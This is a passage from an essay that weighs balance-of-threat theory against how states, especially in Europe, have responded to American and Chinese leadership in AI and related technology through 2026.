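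The elements of threat also rarely change separately. NIPP (2026), an American policy institute, reports that in February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three months later, the Department of Commerce withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted exports of advanced chips, two days before it was due to take effect. A country that wanted chips now had less reason to worry about access, but it also faced a leader more openly committed to winning a race. If that country then built its own data centres, either change could have prompted the decision.

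Precautions by the leader can also make the results ambiguous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI industry more resilient. If the United States did this while showing restraint, and no sabotage followed, its rivals might have been reassured, or they might have expected an attack to fail.

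Capability may also change faster than governments can respond. Finland joined NATO about 11 months after applying, which was quick for an alliance. In the OpenAI study *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. The field would then make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines first goes to sea. A government that felt safe at the start of a two-year forecast might have good reason to feel exposed before the end, even if its view of the leader's intentions had not changed.

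Experts disagree on how soon to expect such changes. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable tasks that people do on a computer, while Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s. A forecaster should therefore check the conditions of each prediction every six months. If one of them no longer holds, she should end the test of that prediction and count only the responses up to that date. She should publish this rule with the predictions.

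## Scoring the theory on technology rivalry so far

Predictions about an AI leader will take years to check, but governments are already responding to one another's technology. A 2024 study applied balance-of-threat theory to China's emerging technologies, using data and government decisions from 2017 to 2023. The researchers concluded that China had become a threat in Walt's sense and that Western states had balanced against it.

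For aggregate power, they looked mainly at AI, quantum computing and big data (the collection and analysis of very large datasets). China led on some measures and trailed on others. It produced 39.78 per cent of the world's AI publications between 2010 and 2021, while the United States produced 10.03 per cent. But its big-data market was worth about $9 billion in 2021, compared with $21 billion for the United States.

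The researchers judged offensive capabilities by military–civil fusion, a Chinese policy of moving technology between private firms and the armed forces. They judged aggressive intentions by covert operations, including espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation, citing a count of 237 Chinese state-sponsored cyber operations between 2005 and 2022. They set geographic proximity aside because a cyberattack can come from anywhere and Chinese firms already supply telecoms networks and data centres far from China.

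They then sorted other states' responses into three levels of balancing:

| Level | Kind of response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Diplomatic and policy coordination | The EU–US Trade and Technology Council, whose first joint statement came in 2021 |
| Moderate | Bans, restrictions and export controls | Britain's decision to remove Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from its 5G networks by 2027 |
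| High | Strategic alignment that excludes China | AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States |

They found examples at every level and concluded that threat explained the pattern better than power did, because the United States was still the strongest state. This is their most useful result. Waltz would expect other states to combine against the leader, but in January 2023 Japan and the Netherlands agreed to join the United States in denying China some advanced chip-making machines. West European governments made a similar choice in the Cold War, but Walt could not have used the Japanese and Dutch cases to build his theory.

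The researchers treated China as the threat, but the United States led in AI. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the linked chips that train and run AI models, and China had 15 per cent. The study can show how states responded to China, and that many sided with the AI leader, but it can't show what they would do if they came to fear that leader.

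### What the study left out

The researchers called their work a plausibility probe, a first look at whether a theory deserves a proper test. That is a reasonable aim for a new subject, but they ended by claiming the "validation" of Walt's theory, which would require a test the theory could have failed.

They quoted Walt's remark that nobody can say beforehand which source of threat will matter most, and they set no weights of their own. They also scored only China. Walt says states ally against the most threatening state, so a test has to compare at least two states. The United States had more power than China and probably stronger offensive capabilities, so China was the greater threat only if intent or distance outweighed those advantages. The researchers had already dropped distance, so intent alone had to outweigh them.

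No state's response to Huawei would clearly have counted against the theory. The researchers treated a full ban as strong balancing and a lighter restriction as weaker balancing, and took both as confirmation. They also described balancing as gradual but set no deadline, so they could place any state that had done little at an early stage.

The study does include states that did not balance against China, but it cites them as evidence of China's power. Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries, China had agreements with 71 countries for "smart city" security projects, and Huawei had 91 commercial contracts for 5G. In many of these deals, a government or network operator chose to buy from the supposed threat, so the study could have used these figures to form a comparison group.

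The comparison could change the result. Suppose 24 of the 30 governments that restricted Chinese technology saw China as a threat, as did 56 of 70 that imposed no restrictions. The share is 80 per cent in both groups, so feeling threatened made no difference to whether a government imposed restrictions. The first group alone would have looked like strong support for Walt.

The loosest example comes from Ethiopia. In a May 2021 5G auction, Vodafone, with American government finance, outbid MTN, which had Huawei's support. The researchers counted this as an African country balancing against China. But Ethiopia gave up nothing by selling to the higher bidder, so the sale doesn't meet the requirement that balancing involve a sacrifice. Most of the diplomatic coordination at the study's lowest level doesn't meet it either.

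The evidence on intent is better in one respect, because research institutes counted the covert operations without considering which governments had imposed bans. However, the researchers accept that perceptions are what matter, and a single worldwide total of operations can't explain why one government banned Huawei and another did not.

Where the researchers did quote governments, the dates are a problem. For example, a passage about states with "revisionist intent" comes from a 2023 American cybersecurity strategy, published five years after Washington began restricting Huawei. A better measure would count the operations that each government had publicly blamed on China before it decided what to do about Chinese suppliers.

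### Threat, alliance or regime type

The researchers acknowledged that most of the states they examined were already American allies, so the new arrangements may only have extended old alliances. They answered that some of the cooperation did not include the United States, and cited an $11 billion chip factory that the Taiwanese company TSMC agreed to build in Germany. This reply is weak because Germany's carmakers need chips, and the government could have wanted the factory whatever it thought of China.

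Britain's decisions on Huawei show how hard it is to tell whether a state is acting out of fear or under an ally's influence. In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei supply part of its 5G network. It reversed the decision in July, after new American sanctions threatened Huawei's supply of chips. Beijing had also just imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, which made Chinese intentions look worse. A follower of Walt can point to Hong Kong, but a sceptic can answer that Britain would have kept Huawei if there had been no new sanctions.

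*The US Way or Huawei?* (Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen 2023) is a more systematic, quantitative study of how secondary states responded to the American campaign against Huawei. It uses a graded measure of responses, which is an improvement because states that did little also have a place on the scale. But the top of the scale is full rejection of Huawei "in accordance with US preference", so a high score could mean that a government feared China, wanted to please Washington, or both.

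The informative cases are allies that did not fear China and states that feared China but were not allies. A few examples give some idea of what a fuller comparison might find:

| | Government that feared China | Government that apparently did not |
|---|---|---|
| American ally | Japan restricted Huawei | Hungary signed no 5G declaration with Washington |
| Not an American ally | India banned TikTok and WeChat | Serbia bought Chinese AI systems |

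Governments that feared China restricted its technology whether or not they were American allies. Alliances alone do not explain this pattern, because Hungary and Japan are both allies but behaved differently, as did India and Serbia, which are not. The evidence is strongest for India, which banned the two apps in June 2020, two weeks after Indian soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops. It is weaker for Hungary, because the main sign that its government did not fear China was its eagerness for Chinese investment, which is close to the behaviour that needs explaining.

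Shared regime type could still account for Japan and India, which are both democracies. Vietnam is a useful check because it is a one-party communist state, has no alliance with the United States, and disputes China's claims at sea. Its military-owned operator, Viettel, used Ericsson, Nokia and its own engineers for its early 5G network, and excluded Huawei. This fits the threat explanation better than either alternative. But these are five hand-picked countries with known outcomes, so they justify running the full comparison but can't replace it.

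They also cast doubt on the decision to drop proximity. India and Vietnam both border China, and each has fought a war with it since 1960. Distance may matter little to an online attack, but it still affects whether a government expects trouble from another country.

### How Europe has responded to the American lead

Europe is the best place to look for resistance to the AI leader, because it has the money to resist and depends heavily on American technology. Blancato (2026) estimates in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* that Europe imports more than 80 per cent of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mainly from the United States.

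On 3 June 2026 the European Commission set out plans to reduce this dependence. They include two proposed laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). Jahangir (*EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness*, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to bar cloud companies from some work if they fail new sovereignty criteria. That would reduce America's ability to coerce Europe, which is one of the conditions for balancing.

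The cost is harder to establish. The plans mention €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €120 billion for semiconductors, but Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that these figures are mostly targets for raising money. *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the package to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which predates Donald Trump's second term. Some of the package is therefore probably industrial policy that the Commission would have proposed under a friendlier American president.

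#### The June cut-off

Nine days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department gave Europe a much better reason to worry when it ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop foreign nationals from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Hoefer 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

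The motive is disputed. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. Hoefer writes that another company had raised the alarm, and mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access. None of these accounts suggests that Washington was trying to coerce Europe.

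European users lost access anyway. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) found that some early testers, including the American firm Cisco, kept a preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency did not. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Washington first relaxed the order for "trusted" American firms. Washington lifted the controls entirely on 30 June.

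The episode resembles the threatened cutoff of access in the earlier predictions, but it doesn't meet their condition. Washington acted without first making a threat, asked for no policy change in return, and cut off every foreign country at once, so there are no unaffected partners for comparison.

The Commission published its proposals nine days before the cut-off, so they can't be a response to it. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) predicted that Brussels would probably see the cut-off as vindication of its sovereignty agenda. That is plausible, but it wouldn't show that the cut-off caused the policy.

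#### Joining the leader's club

Europe's first moves after the cut-off were mostly cooperative. An Axios article, reposted by Ya Libnan as *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), reports that within about two weeks the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure critical minerals and AI supply chains. The Commission also kept asking for access to Mythos, although its spokesman insisted that European law was "not up for negotiation".

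Balance-of-power theory would not have predicted that the Europeans would side with the strongest AI power. Schweller could explain it if membership brought better access to chips. Walt's theory gives two answers. If European officials feared China's hold on critical minerals more than they feared Washington, they were balancing against China with American help. If they feared Washington more, they were bandwagoning, which Walt expects only from states that are weak or have no allies.

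Only evidence of what those officials believed before they signed could settle the matter. A. J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments had decided to work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". He was describing hedging, but his company sells an alternative to American models, so it gains if governments think that way.

#### Later steps

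By the autumn some governments were writing sovereignty requirements into their contracts. The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty*, which draws on Reuters, attributes the change to Trump's return, restrictions on access and disruptions to cloud services. Two of these causes relate to American policy, but an outage would worry a customer whichever country the supplier came from.

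In April the Commission awarded four cloud contracts to European-led groups. They are worth up to €180 million over six years, or €30 million a year, which is a small sum, and only the premium over American prices would count as a cost. On present evidence, therefore, these contracts are hedging.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, went further on 30 November, warning that relying on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others" (Yeni Şafak, *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*). The same day, her special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent. He said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the US and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026).

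Coders should leave von der Leyen's warning out of the intent score, because it concerns what foreign suppliers could do and she was promoting a policy at the time.

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, then met the heads of several large European companies in Paris. UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* reports that Mistral AI, a French developer, and ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, agreed to expand Europe's computing capacity. Macron said they had not yet settled budgets or timetables. He wanted to reduce dependence on both the United States and China, so we can't tell from the announcement which country France considered more threatening.

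None of this is yet clearly balancing under the strict rule. That judgment should change if the EU passes the cloud law and governments then pay much more to avoid American suppliers. Even then, the liberal explanation, that Europe is avoiding an unreliable supplier, would remain plausible, because American supply was already unreliable before Trump's second term. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have capped advanced chip exports to 17 of the EU's 27 members.

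### China's initiatives and the bilateral dialogue

China has responded to the American lead partly by trying to organise other states. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. Almost any theory would predict that the second-strongest AI power would look for partners. A country that joins such a body is balancing against the United States only if it joins because it feels threatened and gives up something to do so, such as access to American chips.

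The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is even less useful as a test. Rivals often talk while they compete, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons, and neither government had to sacrifice anything to announce the talks.

The table shows which theories fit each response and whether anyone pointed to it in advance. "None known" means there seems to be no dated forecast drawn from any of the theories.

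| Response | Theories that would expect it | Advance statement |
|---|---|---|
| European sovereignty programmes | Balance of power; liberal theories; balance of threat, if officials feared Washington | Draghi recommended less dependence in 2024, which was advice and not a forecast |
| European membership of Pax Silica | Schweller, if joining paid; balance of threat, if officials feared China more | None known |
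| China's proposed AI organisation | Balance of power; balance of threat; power transition | None known for this body |
| The US–China AI dialogue | Institutionalist theories, while the others allow it | None known |

Of the four responses, only membership of Pax Silica clearly goes against Waltz's theory or any other. The other three fit so many theories that they barely help to choose between those theories.

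### Walt's verdict on the reaction to Trump

Walt is more confident about the wider reaction to the United States. In his article of 23 January 2026, he argued that former friends were beginning to turn away from Washington, as balance-of-threat theory predicts. The title credits balance-of-power theory, but his argument depends on intent. Trump had claimed territory from Canada, Denmark and Panama, used tariffs to extract concessions, and threatened to use force against Denmark, a NATO ally.

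This is a good case for separating threat from power. America's location did not change between 2024 and 2026, and its military and economic strength changed little, but its president became openly hostile to several allies. If those allies began to resist, perceived intent explains the change much better than power does.

But Walt describes a fairly mild response. He writes that former friends are distancing themselves from the United States, reducing their dependence on it and making new arrangements with one another. His main example is Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's visit to Beijing, where Carney outlined a "new strategic partnership". A trade-minded Canadian leader could do that without joining anything aimed at the United States.

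Walt (2005) had already described such distancing after the invasion of Iraq, writing in *In the National Interest* that many states had been "distancing themselves" from American foreign policy and looking for ways to constrain American power. The main American alliances survived. A forecaster who counts distancing as balancing would have scored a success in both 2005 and 2026, although the United States posed a far greater threat to its allies in 2026.

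#### The year without balancing

Most American allies spent 2025 trying to please Trump. Andreas Kluth, a columnist writing in the Taipei Times (2026), called this an enigma, since an aggressive superpower had not provoked the balancing that Walt's theory predicts. Kluth asked Walt whether the delay had surprised him. "Not really," Walt replied, explaining that resisting the United States is a burden each threatened country hopes others will bear.

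Walt used this explanation before Trump. *Keeping the World "Off-Balance"* (Walt 2000) combined balance-of-threat theory with the theory of collective goods to explain why no coalition formed against the United States after 1991. The addition is sensible, but it again lets American power explain both balancing and its absence. Unless Walt says how long the burden of balancing should hold states back, he can explain a delay of any length.

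Walt (2026) adds another influence of this kind in his later essay, *The Predatory Hegemon*, where he argues that a world with several great powers gives countries more ways to reduce their dependence on the United States. Intent then explains why they want to move away, while the distribution of power helps to explain whether they can. This distinction is reasonable, but it means that threat alone does not predict when they will act.

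The score depends heavily on the deadline. If a forecaster had predicted on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, that America's allies would begin to balance within a year, her prediction would have been a failure, or at best a very doubtful success. Carney said in Davos that countries like his should combine on the day her deadline expired, and Walt's article appeared three days later. With a two-year deadline and a loose definition of balancing, she could have claimed that the theory was right.

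Walt's exceptions don't explain the delay either. Britain and South Korea are not weak states, and the European governments had one another as possible allies. Their flattery of Trump in 2025 therefore counts against the theory, unless they were buying time to prepare. Their internal papers could show whether they were.

#### What Walt had said beforehand

In a February 2024 interview with Fletcher Security Review, Walt warned that leaders who ignore the interests of others will "provoke lots of opposition". He deserves some credit, because the warning follows from his theory and he gave it before the events. But he did not name a country, date or form of opposition. According to a review in Washington Monthly, his book on responses to American primacy describes choices ranging from opposition to accommodation, a range that includes both the flattery of 2025 and the resistance of 2026.

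Walt was less successful in predicting what Trump would do. He called the world's fears mostly exaggerated in *Another Trump Presidency Won’t Much Change U.S. Foreign Policy* (Walt 2024), and argued in GZERO Media's *Biden vs Trump foreign policy* that Biden and Trump differed less than people thought. By March 2025 he had changed his mind, admitting in *What I Got Wrong About Trump’s Second Term* (Walt 2025) that he "didn't entirely see this coming".

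These mistakes do not count against balance-of-threat theory, which predicts how states respond to a threat but does not explain how the threat arises. However, they weaken the claim that nobody should be surprised, because a reader who had accepted Walt's view of Trump in January 2024 would have had no reason to expect America's allies to start balancing.

Walt's *What IR Theory Predicts About Trump 2.0* (2025), published two weeks after the inauguration, is the best place to look for a real advance prediction. To count as a test, a prediction in it would have to specify a response and when it should happen. Other writers did not need his theory to expect trouble. James Lindsay and Ivo Daalder warned that allies might stop following Washington or move towards its rivals, in an article Lindsay summarised in a post for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

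Brooks and Wohlforth take a rival view. In *World Out of Balance*, they say they had concluded that the traditional fear of a countervailing coalition no longer constrained the United States. Walt's military expectations are now not very different, since he told Kluth that he did not expect a NATO without the United States to ally with China. A defence pact against Washington among a group of former American allies would distinguish the two views, as would many more years of threats without such a pact.

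A forecaster cannot test a prediction against events she already knew about when she wrote it. This applies to Walt's article and to anyone who now uses the events of 2026 to show that balance-of-threat theory works for AI. A forecaster can use the June cut-off to choose weights and Europe's current spending as a baseline, but she has to test the theory on what governments do afterwards. For example, she could predict that by the end of 2028 the European governments with the highest intent scores for the United States will be paying a larger premium for non-American cloud services than equally dependent governments with low scores. If they are not, the theory will have failed that test.
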